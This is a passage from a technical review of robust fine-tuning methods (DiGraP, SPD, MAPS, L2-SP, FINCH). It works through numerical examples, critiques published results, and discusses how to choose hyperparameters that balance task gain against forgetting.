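PCGrad converges to a Pareto critical point if the two losses are convex and the step size is small enough. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) restates this theorem but criticises PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step. PCGrad also works well only if it projects the gradients in random order, and the paper takes this as a sign that removing the conflicting part isn't always right. The theorem is of little use for fine-tuning, because θ0 is already Pareto critical, so a method that stayed at θ0 would satisfy it.

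Full PCGrad would nearly stall too. The combined step in the example reduces the drift, because (0.2, 1.6)·(2, 0) is positive. This happens whenever the two gradients conflict but are not exactly opposite. After the first step away from θ0, the drift could grow only because a straight step perpendicular to it ends slightly further from θ0 than it began.

### The DiGraP step

Huang and colleagues adapted PCGrad to fine-tuning in their method DiGraP (directional gradient projection). It changes only the task gradient, and it can remove just part of the conflict. In each layer, if g₁·g₂ is zero or positive, DiGraP uses the task gradient as it is. If g₁·g₂ is negative, it uses

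g = g₁ − ω (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

where the projection strength ω lies between 0 and 1.

In the example, the component of (−3, 1) along (2, 0) is (−3, 0). With ω = 0.5, DiGraP removes half of this component and uses (−1.5, 1). With ω = 1, it removes all of it and uses (0, 1), so the step is perpendicular to (2, 0). With ω = 0, DiGraP is the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

The gradient of L2-SP is g₁ + λg₂. DiGraP's gradient has the same form, with

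λ = −ω g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²

in a layer with a conflict and λ = 0 in any other. For ω = 0.5, λ is 0.5 × 6/4 = 0.75, and (−3, 1) + 0.75 × (2, 0) is again (−1.5, 1). Each layer therefore has its own penalty strength, which changes at every step even if ω is constant.

This λ equals ω times the size of the outward component, divided by the drift, so a given ω produces a very strong penalty when the drift is small. Suppose the weights have taken one step from θ0 with learning rate α, and the next task gradient is the same as the first. The drift is then α‖g₁‖, and λ is ω/α. With ω = 1 and α = 0.01, λ is 100, which is enough to cancel the whole second step.

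In the two-weight example with curvatures 10 and 0.1, this can leave the weights far from the optimum. If ω is 1 from the second step onwards and α is 0.01, they stop near (0.1, 0.001), where the task loss is 4.10, compared with 5.05 at θ0 and zero at the optimum.

#### Where the weights settle

DiGraP and L2-SP match for a single step but not for a whole run. L2-SP with a fixed λ stops where the task gradient and the penalty's gradient cancel. DiGraP with a fixed ω below 1 always keeps part of the outward component, so with exact gradients it stops only where the task gradient is zero. In the two-weight example, a run with ω = 0.5 takes a different path from ordinary fine-tuning but ends at the same point, (1, 1), so it doesn't trade off task loss against drift.

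Noise changes this, because training computes each gradient from a small batch of examples. DiGraP weakens the gradients that push outward and leaves those that push inward at full strength, so the weights can settle before the average task gradient reaches zero. If the noise is normally distributed and ω is 0.5, the outward movement stops when the average outward push has fallen to about 0.28 times its standard deviation across batches. This calculation assumes plain gradient descent and ignores the growth in drift from sideways steps. The compromise depends on the batch size as well as on ω, because quadrupling the batch size halves the noise, and the weights would then settle where the average gradient is smaller and the drift is usually larger.

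Setting ω to 1 limits the drift more firmly, because each step can then add at most α²‖g₁‖² to the squared drift. After T steps, the drift is at most αG√T, where G is the largest gradient length. With α = 0.01, G = 1 and 10,000 steps, the drift can't exceed 1, while it could reach 100 with ordinary gradient descent.

This guarantee fails with Adam, because DiGraP changes the gradient before Adam rescales it separately for each weight. Suppose the displacement is (1, 1) and full projection leaves the gradient (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the displacement. If the first weight's gradients are typically ten times larger than the second's, Adam's step is proportional to (−0.1, 1), which moves the weights outward. Adam's running average of earlier gradients can also move them outward. Huang and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent for image classification with a ResNet-50 and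 AdamW for their experiments with PaliGemma, so ω has a slightly different meaning in the two settings.

### How DiGraP learns ω

Huang and colleagues want ω to start small, so that the model can learn the task, and to grow as the weights move further from θ0. They treat ω as a trainable parameter instead of programming this schedule directly, and use the next batch to decide whether ω should have been larger or smaller, much as FTP does with its radii.

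Let p be the component of the task gradient along the displacement, so that a DiGraP step is

θ_new = θ − αg₁ + αωp.

A slightly larger ω would have moved the new weights a little further along p. If the next batch gives a task gradient g₁′ at the new weights, the chain rule gives

derivative of the task loss with respect to ω = α g₁′·p.

DiGraP normalises this number and uses Adam, with a separate learning rate μ, to move ω in the opposite direction. It then clips ω to between 0 and 1. The projection is undefined at θ0 because the displacement there is zero, so p must be treated as zero there and ω can't change before the third step.

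In a conflict, p points back towards θ0. A negative derivative means a stronger pull-back would have lowered the task loss on the new batch, so ω grows. In the example, p is (−3, 0). If the next gradient is (0.5, 1), the derivative is −1.5α and ω grows. If the next gradient is (−2, 1), the derivative is 6α and ω shrinks, because the task loss still falls as the weights move away from θ0.

In this rule, the displacement affects p only through its direction, so the update is the same whether the drift is 0.01 or 10. If ω grows late in training, it is because moving outward now affects the loss on the batches differently.

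The published rule also updates ω after steps without a conflict. Since ω had no effect on those steps, the true derivative is zero, but the rule applies the same formula. On those steps, p points outward, and ω grows if the next gradient pushes outward. With or without a conflict, ω falls when two successive gradients push a layer the same way along the displacement, and rises when they push opposite ways.

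So ω measures reversals. In the two-weight example with exact gradients and α = 0.01, every step from θ0 to (1, 1) pushes outward and is therefore a conflict, but the derivative is always positive, so ω stays at 0. DiGraP with a trained ω is then identical to ordinary fine-tuning, whereas L2-SP with λ = 1 stops at (0.909, 0.091).

Huang and colleagues plotted the average ω over all layers. It rose from zero and levelled off, and it was larger for larger μ. They take this to confirm their reasoning about the early and late stages of training, but noise could produce a similar curve. Because ω starts at its lower limit, it can only go up at first, and random reversals would then keep it moving between 0 and 1. With μ = 100, the largest value they tried, most Adam updates would move ω straight to 0 or 1.

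The comparison of trained and fixed ω isn't decisive either. For PaliGemma on DomainNet, training ω gave slightly higher OOD accuracy than each of three fixed values with μ = 0.5, but slightly lower accuracy than all three with μ = 0.1.

### Two discrepancies in the DiGraP paper

The pseudocode reverses the conflict test in the text. It uses the unmodified task gradient when g₁·g₂ is negative, and projects when g₁·g₂ is zero or positive.

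This would be a very different method, because it would weaken every step towards θ0 and leave steps away from it unchanged. With a task gradient of (3, 1), a displacement of (2, 0) and ω = 0.5, the pseudocode gives (1.5, 1), which halves the movement back towards θ0. The equivalent penalty strength is −0.75, which penalises being close to θ0, so the model would tend to drift further from θ0 than in ordinary fine-tuning.

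The second discrepancy is in the formula for the equivalent penalty, which divides by ‖g₁‖² instead of ‖g₂‖². In the example ‖g₁‖² is 10, so the printed formula gives λ = 0.3 where the derivation gives 0.75. The resulting gradient would be (−2.4, 1), which removes only a fifth of the outward component instead of half. The mistake may have come from PCGrad, which divides by ‖g₁‖² when it projects the displacement instead of the task gradient.

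The revised version of the paper still contains both discrepancies. The wrong denominator is probably harmless, because the pseudocode never uses λ and computes the projection correctly. It matters only if Huang and colleagues also used the printed formula to plot λ by layer. The reversed test in the pseudocode is probably a misprint, since the text, the diagram and the penalty formula all have the opposite sign. It is more serious, though, because the text and the pseudocode can't both describe the program that produced the results, and only the released code can show which one does.

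In the plot of λ by layer, regularisation was weaker in the early vision layers than in the later ones, and similar across the language layers. Huang and colleagues suggest that weaker regularisation helps the early layers preserve their low-level features. This explanation is hard to follow because a weaker penalty lets a layer move further from its pre-trained features. The early layers may instead have had smaller or less frequent conflicts. In contrast, TPGM's learned radii held the lower layers closest to θ0.

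### Selective projection decay

Selective projection decay (SPD), the 2024 method of Tian and colleagues, also uses the sign of g₁·g₂, but acts when it is positive. SPD first lets Adam take its usual step, from θ to θ̃. For each layer it then computes

c = −g₁·(θ − θ0),

using the same task gradient that Adam has just received. If c is zero or positive, SPD accepts θ̃. If c is negative, the newest gradient is pushing the layer back towards θ0, and SPD applies

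θ_new = θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ0).

The deviation ratio r is the fraction of the new drift that this step added:

r = max(0, γ_new − γ_old) / γ_new,

where γ_old is the layer's drift before Adam's step and γ_new its drift afterwards. SPD replaces the learning rate in the decoupled L2-SP step with r, which makes λ easy to interpret through the identity between penalty steps and projection. When the drift has grown, the final drift is γ_new − λ(γ_new − γ_old).

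Suppose Adam's step has increased a layer's drift from 0.40 to 0.50. Then r is 0.2, and the effect of λ is as follows.

| λ | Final drift | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | keeps all of the growth |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | keeps half of the growth |
| 1 | 0.40 | returns to the previous drift |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | ends closer to θ0 than before the step |

With λ = 1, SPD projects the layer onto a ball whose radius is the layer's previous drift. The projection is exact even with Adam, because SPD corrects the weights after Adam's step. The meaning of λ also doesn't depend on the learning rate or the scale of the loss. Tian and colleagues recommend starting with λ = 1, and they used values from 0.5 to 2.2.

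#### Where the condition comes from

Tian and colleagues derive SPD's condition by treating the strength of L2-SP, λ, as trainable. In the decoupled step θ̃ − λα(θ̃ − θ0), a larger λ moves the weights towards θ0. If the next task gradient is g₁′, the derivative of the task loss with respect to λ is −α g₁′·(θ̃ − θ0). When this is negative, gradient descent would increase λ. SPD uses only the sign of the derivative to decide whether to apply the decay, and leaves λ at the value the user chose.

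TPGM and FTP use the same derivative, up to scaling, to adjust their radii, and DiGraP uses it after a conflict to adjust ω. TPGM, FTP and SPD already used the gradient's component along the displacement before DiGraP, although Huang and colleagues call DiGraP the first robust fine-tuning method to consider the direction of gradients. DiGraP's new contribution is to use that component to change the gradient itself.

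#### Why SPD needs momentum or noise

When the gradient points inward, a step normally moves the weights inward too, so SPD has nothing to correct. For example, with a task gradient g₁ of (3, 1), a displacement g₂ of (2, 0) and a learning rate α of 0.1, plain gradient descent reduces the drift from 2 to 1.70. SPD's condition is satisfied because c is −6, but r is zero because the drift hasn't grown. Plain gradient descent increases the drift despite an inward gradient only if α‖g₁‖² is greater than 2g₁·g₂, which in this example requires a learning rate above 1.2.

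Adam's momentum creates the cases SPD is designed for. Suppose earlier gradients have all pushed a weight away from its pre-trained value, and the newest one pushes it back. Adam uses a running average of the gradients, so it may still move the weight outward, say from 0.40 to 0.50. SPD with λ = 1 undoes that movement. Tian and colleagues argue that momentum helps a network trained from scratch to escape poor solutions, but can carry a good pre-trained model into regions of higher loss.

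Noise creates other cases, especially early in training, when even a sideways step can increase a small drift. It also determines which layers SPD selects. If the noise is normally distributed and the average outward push on a layer is twice its standard deviation between batches, only about 2% of batches satisfy the condition. If the average push is zero, half do. SPD therefore rarely selects layers where moving outward reduces the loss on nearly all batches, which is what Tian and colleagues mean by prioritising layers with consistent improvement.

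They give a separate argument for the start of training, when the displacement is too small to show a trend. It uses the product of two successive gradients, which they say estimates the squared length of the average gradient minus the variance. A negative product would then mean that noise outweighs the signal.

The estimate is wrong because the variance cancels out. If a single weight's gradient is equally likely to be 3 or −1, its mean is 1 and its variance is 4, so the formula gives −3. But the four equally likely products of two independent gradients are 9, −3, −3 and 1, and their average is 1, the square of the mean. A weaker version of the conclusion still holds, since negative products are more common when the noise is large relative to the mean.

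The argument also assumes that the first displacement points opposite the first gradient. This holds for plain gradient descent, but Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. If the first two gradients are (10, 0.1) and (1, −5), their dot product is positive, but the second gradient pushes the weights back against Adam's first step.

#### One strength for every layer

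Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, built on SPD to fine-tune models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Two of them, Chengyue Huang and Zsolt Kira, had worked on both DiGraP and SPD. *MAPS* restates SPD's condition with the original sign, so the sign in the SPD paper is not a misprint.

MAPS varies λ across the model instead of using one value throughout. On simulated robot tasks under changed conditions, robust fine-tuning with a single λ had a success rate of 13.6%, compared with 8.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, but just freezing DINOv2, one of the model's two image encoders, gave 33.6%. MAPS therefore holds the early vision layers closest to their pre-trained values and relaxes λ linearly towards the later language layers.

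Layers can drift by different amounts under a shared λ because SPD determines separately for each layer when to act and measures how much drift the last step added. Both steps use only the fine-tuning data, so SPD lets a layer move if its changes consistently lower the task loss, even if those changes destroy features that matter only under other conditions. MAPS adds prior knowledge about which layers to protect.

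### Opposite tests for the same purpose

DiGraP and SPD agree on the quantity to examine and disagree on which sign calls for action.

| Method | Task gradient pushes outward (g₁·g₂ < 0) | Task gradient pushes inward (g₁·g₂ > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| DiGraP, as described in the text | Removes a fraction ω of the outward component | No change |
| DiGraP, pseudocode | No change | Removes a fraction ω of the inward component |
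| SPD | No change | Reverses growth in drift, with strength λ |

DiGraP's reasoning is based on the trade-off between task loss and distance from the pre-trained weights, θ0. Lowering the task loss increases that distance only when a step points outward, so outward steps are where a method must set how much drift to allow. If drift damages OOD accuracy, restraining only the inward steps would fail to prevent most of the damage, because outward steps take a model far from θ0.

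The weights have to move away from θ0 for the model to learn the task, so SPD allows drift as long as the newest gradient supports it. When a step along the negative gradient would instead bring the weights back towards θ0, further drift adds distance with no apparent benefit. The weights are then not even Pareto critical for the two objectives, since a small step towards θ0 would reduce both task loss and distance. SPD is meant to prevent this wasted drift, and it never increases task loss to reduce drift when the gradients are exact.

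In the two-weight example, SPD also has no effect under plain gradient descent, because every step toward (1, 1) moves away from the pre-trained weights. Both methods reach the optimum with a drift of 1.414. Their effect in real training comes mainly from noise, momentum and changes of direction, which the two-objective formulation doesn't include.

Late in training, when the average push is small and noise dominates, both DiGraP and SPD favour inward movement. DiGraP weakens outward batches, and SPD cancels drift that inward batches oppose. This may explain why their opposite tests can lead to similar models. When PaliGemma was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, the two methods finished within one percentage point of each other on all ten test sets. But the experiments used different batch sizes, and LoRA makes both methods measure displacement from zero in the two added matrices,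 so this agreement is weak evidence that the choice of test doesn't matter.

### Is a tuned weighted sum enough?

In 2022 Vitaly Kurin and others found that adding the task losses together, with standard regularisation, matched or beat specialised multi-task methods such as MGDA and PCGrad in both supervised and reinforcement learning. They suggested that the specialised methods help partly because they act as regularisers. In the same year Derrick Xin and others compared such methods with weighted sums of the losses, over a range of weights, and found that the methods did no better. They warned that poorly tuned baselines can make a new optimiser look better than it is.

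Defenders of the specialised methods have two replies. First, Yuzheng Hu and others proved in 2023 that, for linear networks with too little capacity to fit all tasks, a weighted sum can miss parts of the Pareto front whatever the weights. This is the limitation described earlier for fronts that bulge upwards. Second, searching for good weights can take a lot of computation. Ten tasks have nine independent weights, and trying five values of each would take nearly two million training runs.

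In fine-tuning, the weighted sum is L2-SP, and the practical reply is weaker because there is only one λ to search. It is somewhat stronger if every layer needs its own λ, which DiGraP and SPD in effect provide. The theoretical reply doesn't support these two methods, because neither searches for the parts of the front that the weighted sum misses. With exact gradients, neither is even guaranteed to stop at a compromise.

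If specialised methods work as regularisers, as has been suggested, that is hardly a drawback here, since the second objective is meant to regularise. Conflict-removing methods also have less to fix. In multi-task learning, a conflict can slow progress on a task that the network should learn, whereas task loss and drift conflict whenever a model learns by moving away from θ0.

A comparison on task loss and drift alone couldn't settle the question either, because drift, unlike the losses in multi-task learning, is only a proxy for what people care about.

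The warning about baselines applies fully here. Huang and colleagues report L2-SP and ordinary fine-tuning as one row in their LoRA experiments because, they argue, weight decay on LoRA's matrices already pulls the model towards θ0. But the weight decay was 0.0001 and the learning rate at most 0.001, so weight decay shrank the matrices by at most one part in ten million per step, or about 1% over 100,000 steps. The baseline therefore had practically no penalty, and the experiment can't show that DiGraP beats a tuned baseline.

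Tian and colleagues made a fairer comparison using CLIP and DomainNet's clipart images. None of the eleven non-zero values of λ they tried for L2-SP raised OOD accuracy by more than half a point over no penalty, while SPD raised it by up to 4.4 points. This is the best evidence here that a selective method can do something a single tuned penalty can't. It doesn't rule out the weighted sum, because every layer had the same λ and the penalty probably passed through Adam's scaling. The comparison lacks a decoupled L2-SP baseline with a few separately tuned strengths, for example one each for the early layers, the late layers and the output layer.

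## Choosing the balance during and after training

Every method described so far has a setting that controls how much drift is allowed in exchange for a lower task loss. The best value depends on the OOD data, which are usually unavailable when someone has to choose it. A team that fine-tunes a model on photographs may not know that its users will send sketches, and if it had labelled sketches, it could train on them.

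### What in-distribution accuracy can select

Tian and colleagues chose the strength of SPD by cross-validation and kept the model with the highest ID validation accuracy. Huang and colleagues did the same for DiGraP. This procedure can rule out a restraint so strong that the model underfits, and it can favour some restraint over none when the model would otherwise overfit. But when two models do equally well on photographs, it cannot identify which does better on sketches.

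Wortsman and colleagues found such models by changing only the learning rate. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet for 10 passes through the data at rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points, while accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. Over a wider range, raising the rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under distribution shift by 8 points, so selecting by ImageNet accuracy favoured the less robust model.

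A more cautious rule is to choose the setting with the strongest restraint among those whose ID accuracy is within, say, half a point of the best. Of the two learning rates above, this picks the lower one, which was more robust. The rule relies on the hypothesis that less drift means better OOD accuracy, which can't be tested with ID data.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | Values | Effect of a larger value |
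|---|---|---|
| λ in L2-SP | 0.0000001 to 0.1 (tried) | Stronger pull towards θ0 |
| MARS radius shared by all layers | 4 to 64 (chosen) | More drift allowed |
| λ in SPD | 0.5 to 2.2 (chosen) | Reverses more of the last step's drift |
| μ in DiGraP | 0.008 to 1 (chosen), 0.01 to 100 (tried) | Faster changes in the projection strength ω |

The strength of the L2-SP penalty is the hardest setting to guess, because a search has to cover several powers of ten and each value needs a full training run. A radius is in the same units as the weights, but few people know how far a layer should move.

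SPD's λ is a ratio, and a value of 1 always means returning to the previous drift. Tian and colleagues chose 0.5 for PaliGemma, 0.7 and 1.2 for two sizes of the language model LLaMA with LoRA, 1.4 for CLIP on ImageNet, and 2.2 for image segmentation. These values differ by less than a factor of five, although the models and tasks have little in common.

Users of the trainable version of DiGraP set μ, the learning rate for ω, rather than ω itself. Huang and colleagues argue that DiGraP is easier to tune than L2-SP because ω lies between 0 and 1, but μ has no natural scale. The chosen values were 0.008 for the language model T5, 0.1 for a ResNet-50, 0.5 for PaliGemma and 1 for CLIP. These span a factor of 125, so μ is no easier to guess than a radius, unless the value of μ hardly matters.

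### A flat sweep of μ

Huang and colleagues present evidence that the choice of μ hardly matters. They trained with five values of μ in each of three experiments, ranging from 0.01 to 100 in the two with PaliGemma and from 0.01 to 10 in the one with CLIP. (One caption for PaliGemma gives the largest value as 10, but the column headings and the plot of ω give 100.)

| Experiment | ID accuracy across the sweep | OOD accuracy across the sweep | Ordinary fine-tuning, ID and OOD |
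|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, DomainNet | 92.45 to 92.72 | 59.96 to 61.17 | 92.57 and 59.60 |
| PaliGemma, visual questions | 86.85 to 87.40 | 62.78 to 63.52 | 86.29 and 62.64 |
| CLIP, DomainNet | 86.00 to 86.14 | 50.79 to 51.25 | 86.5 and 49.82 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that DiGraP is "more controllable and less sensitive", but these two properties conflict. If a setting controls a trade-off, moving it in one direction should raise OOD accuracy or reduce drift while lowering ID accuracy. In the first experiment, OOD accuracy for μ = 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 100 was 60.95, 59.96, 61.17, 60.31 and 60.40, with no consistent trend. The tables give one score per setting and no spread between repeated runs, so these differences may be noise.

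Larger values of μ produced larger values of ω, but ω seems to have had little effect on the final model. When Huang and colleagues fixed ω at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, OOD accuracy was 60.39, 60.11 and 60.82, and ID accuracy varied by at most 0.14 points. One would expect this if a fixed ω below 1 changes the path of training more than its endpoint, as in the two-weight example.

The flat results suggest that DiGraP can achieve its usual result without a search over μ. They give no evidence that μ can produce a more conservative model. The sweeps list accuracy but not drift, so μ may have changed the drift without affecting accuracy. In the clipart experiment, by comparison, SPD's λ cut the drift by nearly half over its range.

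In the first experiment, selecting μ by ID accuracy would have picked 0.5, which also had the best OOD score. The second-best value by ID accuracy, μ = 0.1, was only 0.04 points behind but had the worst OOD score of the five.

### Learning rate, batch size and number of steps

The learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data also limit drift, without using θ0. Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate at each step, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps is a rough ceiling on how far a weight can move. The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of passes, divided by the batch size. Halving the batch size doubles the number of steps, and stopping early reduces it.

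The learning rate affects retention, meaning how much of the pre-trained model's ability survives fine-tuning, even when the task loss ends up the same. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four language models with about a billion weights each on Anthropic's dialogues for training assistants. They used a range of learning rates and tracked retention with six tests of general ability. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher rates had retained less of their earlier ability.

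Rofin and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning rotated each model's internal features, using the average angle between the main directions in which the activations varied before and after. At equal training loss, higher learning rates had rotated the features further. They explain this by considering a single update. As the step gets longer, the angle grows roughly in proportion, but each increase in length reduces the loss by less, so a longer step rotates the features more for each unit of loss it removes.

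The two-weight example behaves similarly. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 reaches a task loss of 0.082 at a drift of 0.92. With a rate of 0.19, just below the 0.2 at which training diverges, the first weight jumps back and forth across its optimum. When the loss reaches 0.082, the second weight has moved to 0.33 and the drift is 1.16. Runs with the same loss can therefore have different drift. Rofin and colleagues reason that models with the same training loss have moved equivalent distances with respect to the task, but they report the rotation of features, not the drift in weights. Some of the lost ability might come from drift alone.

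A learning rate is large or small only relative to the sharpness of the loss, which is its greatest curvature. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pre-training and found that later checkpoints were sharper and lost more ability at the same fine-tuning rate. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, this forgetting increased suddenly at the stage where its developers began to lower the pre-training rate. A rate that is safe for one checkpoint may therefore be too high for a later one. They recommend the smallest rate that doesn't reduce performance on the new task, the cautious rule described above. However, they measured only training loss and say they can't advise on how to balance retention against performance on new examples.

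A small fixed learning rate can also limit how much a model learns from fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught the language model Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score on questions about them from 53.5% to 83.5%, but lowered its scores on four general tests by an average of 9.6 points. A small fixed rate lowered the general scores by only 1.5 points on average, but raised the score on the new facts to just 65.8%.

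Their alternative, FINCH, changes the rate during training. They prove that one step of gradient descent with learning rate η on a batch with loss L raises the loss on old tasks by at most

C₁η√L + C₂η²L,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. Setting η = κ/√L, for some chosen κ, keeps the first term the same at every step. If the batch loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. In practice FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate at 0.00005. On the invented authors it reached 83.3% and lost nothing on average on the general tests. With Llama-3-8B it reached 84.3% and lost 1.2 points, against 83.3% and 9.0 points for ordinary fine-tuning.

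The bound assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, so the bound is better read as motivation than as a guarantee. The comparison also depends on how Prashant and colleagues chose the baseline checkpoints. They swept each baseline's settings and reported the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the new task, regardless of retention.

### Tuning for both gain and retention

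*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) examines how much that rule can distort a comparison. Several earlier papers had concluded that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model on demonstrations written by someone else, causes forgetting because the model didn't generate the text itself. Joshi and colleagues suspected that the training settings were responsible.

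Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they repeated the work on the 14B version. They fine-tuned it separately on three tasks:

- chemistry questions with four options (2,674 training examples)
- tool use, where the model must choose the right software calls and arguments (4,046 examples)
- questions from the US bar exam (1,501 examples).

They measured retention as average accuracy over nine kinds of test: writing code, following instructions, truthfulness, general knowledge, common sense, working out what pronouns refer to, mathematics, resisting jailbreaks and refusing harmful requests. For each task they tried seven learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001 and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, with two passes through the data and three random seeds. They used no weight decay and no regularisation towards θ0.

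They compared this with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld and others had proposed earlier in 2026 to reduce forgetting. In SDFT, the model writes its own answer. A slowly updated copy of the model, with the demonstration in its prompt, supplies the target probabilities for each word.

#### One point of tool use for nine points of retention

The clearest result comes from two runs of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on tool use. Joshi and colleagues averaged six tests of the abilities the model had before fine-tuning, following a previous study.

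| | Tool use | Average of six earlier abilities | Following instructions | Code | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.24 | 64.97 | 73.26 | 64.02 | 71.76 |
| Rate 0.00001, batch 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 | 69.86 | 61.18 | 71.57 |
| Rate 0.00005, batch 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 | 40.05 | 47.36 | 70.48 |

The gentler run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on the earlier abilities. Anyone choosing by tool use alone would pick the other run, but the 1.03-point difference is a single example in a test set of 97, and scores varied by about that much between seeds.

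Peak learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a ceiling on how far the weights can move. This was 0.0051 for the gentler run, which took about 506 steps, and 0.0063 for the other, which took about 126. A difference of a quarter seems too small to explain the difference in retention, which suggests that the size of individual steps was responsible. Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no retention tests. They tracked the loss on the new task and weight drift in three norms, both absolute and relative to the size of the weights. None of these measures differed noticeably between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it.

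Aggressive settings sometimes did worse on both the new task and earlier abilities. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions with settings from another study, and the model gained 9.3 points on the new task but lost 33.0 on earlier abilities. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it gained 12.1 points and lost nothing. Any sensible selection rule would reject the first run if the search included the second. There was a trade-off when the same model learned to follow instructions, because the aggressive settings gained more than the gentler ones (22.6 points against 18.2) but also lost more (25.9 against 1.6).

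Scores fell most on tests where the model writes a free answer. At the highest learning rate, they fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. Checking only multiple-choice questions could therefore miss most of the drop. A third pass through the data at a low rate didn't match the gains from higher rates, so taking more steps only partly makes up for taking smaller ones. At low rates, a batch size of 16 generally did as well as or better than larger batches on the new task, with no extra forgetting.

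#### A weighted sum and a budget

Joshi and colleagues propose two rules for choosing among finished runs. Let G be the gain on the new task and F the average loss on earlier abilities, both in percentage points on validation data. The first rule picks the run with the largest G − F. The second sets a limit ε and picks the run with the largest G among those with F ≤ ε.

These are the two classical methods from the discussion of the Pareto front, applied to measured abilities instead of task loss and drift. The first uses a weighted sum with equal weights, and the second limits one objective. On chemistry, choosing by the new task alone gained 2.2 points more than the equal-weight rule but lost 7.1 points more on the earlier abilities.

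On the bar exam, the two rules select very different runs. The equal-weight rule selects a run of supervised fine-tuning that gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. With a budget of 2 or 3 points, the best run gained only 7.3. Because F is an average over nine abilities, the equal-weight rule can let a one-point gain on the exam offset a nine-point loss in one of them. The equal-weight choice lost 19 points of accuracy in mathematics and 23 in following instructions.

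When there are few runs to choose from, the result can depend heavily on the exact budget. For SDFT on the bar exam, raising the budget from 2 to 3 points increased the best gain from 8.6 to 18.5. But a budget can also select runs that no weighted sum would. Suppose one run gains 7.3 and loses 2, another gains 23.3 and loses 9.9, and a third gains 14 and loses 6. Whatever weight we put on F, one of the first two scores higher than the third, but a budget of 6 selects the third.

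Under the equal-weight rule, supervised fine-tuning was about as good as SDFT on chemistry and tool use. SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4. It also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. For tool use, Joshi and colleagues had to use the same 97 examples for both selection and reporting, so those scores are somewhat optimistic.

Both rules measure retention directly, so they don't depend on drift being a good proxy for it. However, they require tests of the abilities worth keeping, and they don't protect untested abilities. They also don't measure OOD accuracy on the new task.

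#### Searching with fewer tests and fewer runs

Running nine tests on every model takes a lot of compute. The abilities mostly rose and fell together across runs, so Joshi and colleagues checked whether three tests would be enough. Of the 84 possible sets of three, 23 led to the same choice as the full set on chemistry for both supervised fine-tuning and SDFT. They used one of these sets (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) on the other two tasks, where it again led to the same choices as the full set. Using any of the other 22 sets would have lowered G − F by less than 1.4 points.

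Their second method needs fewer runs, four per task instead of 21 for supervised fine-tuning. It starts with a batch size of 16 and the middle learning rate. If the model loses more than 2 points of earlier ability, the search moves to lower rates, and otherwise to higher ones, halving the range each time. It then tries a larger batch at the best rate and stops if that doesn't help. The method found the best run for chemistry and tool use, but on the bar exam its run scored 2.72 points below the best on G − F. The best bar exam run under the equal-weight rule lost 9.9 points of earlier ability, far more than the search's 2-point limit.

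A rate from the literature cannot easily replace such a search. The equal-weight rule gave rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005 for supervised fine-tuning of the 7B model. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) selected rates of 0.000001 and 0.000003 for other Qwen models on another task, and found that sensitivity to the learning rate depends on both the model and the new task. The training data also matter. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), high rates preserved earlier abilities when training also included text the model had generated, although most of those experiments used models with no more than 46 million weights.

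### A separate strength for each module

MAPS, the version of SPD for robot-control models, sets the balance separately for each part of the model. Huang and colleagues put the layers in order, from the image encoder DINOv2 through a second encoder, SigLIP, to the language model. Layer k out of K then gets the strength

λₖ = λ_max [1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1)].

Only λ_max has to be chosen. With five layers and λ_max = 0.5, the penalty strengths are 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. New parts, such as the one that outputs movements, have no pre-trained values, so they are trained without a penalty.

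The order came from the freezing experiments mentioned earlier, which used SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks. Freezing SigLIP helped nearly as much as freezing DINOv2 (29.7% and 33.6% success under changed conditions, respectively), while freezing the language model reduced success almost to zero. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, freezing the early language layers worked best, though it was nearly useless on SimplerEnv. Huang and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer a graded restraint to freezing.

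MAPS gave its largest simulated gain with MiniVLA-OFT, a small robot-control model. On SimplerEnv, success rose from 13.5% to 30.0% on the training tasks and from 8.9% to 35.8% under changed conditions. The gains under changed conditions were smaller with OpenVLA-OFT (8.7% to 17.1%) and MiniVLA-VQ (32.9% to 34.4%). MAPS was only about 2 points better than freezing DINOv2 alone. On LIBERO, it improved all four models under changed conditions, but none succeeded more than 7% of the time.

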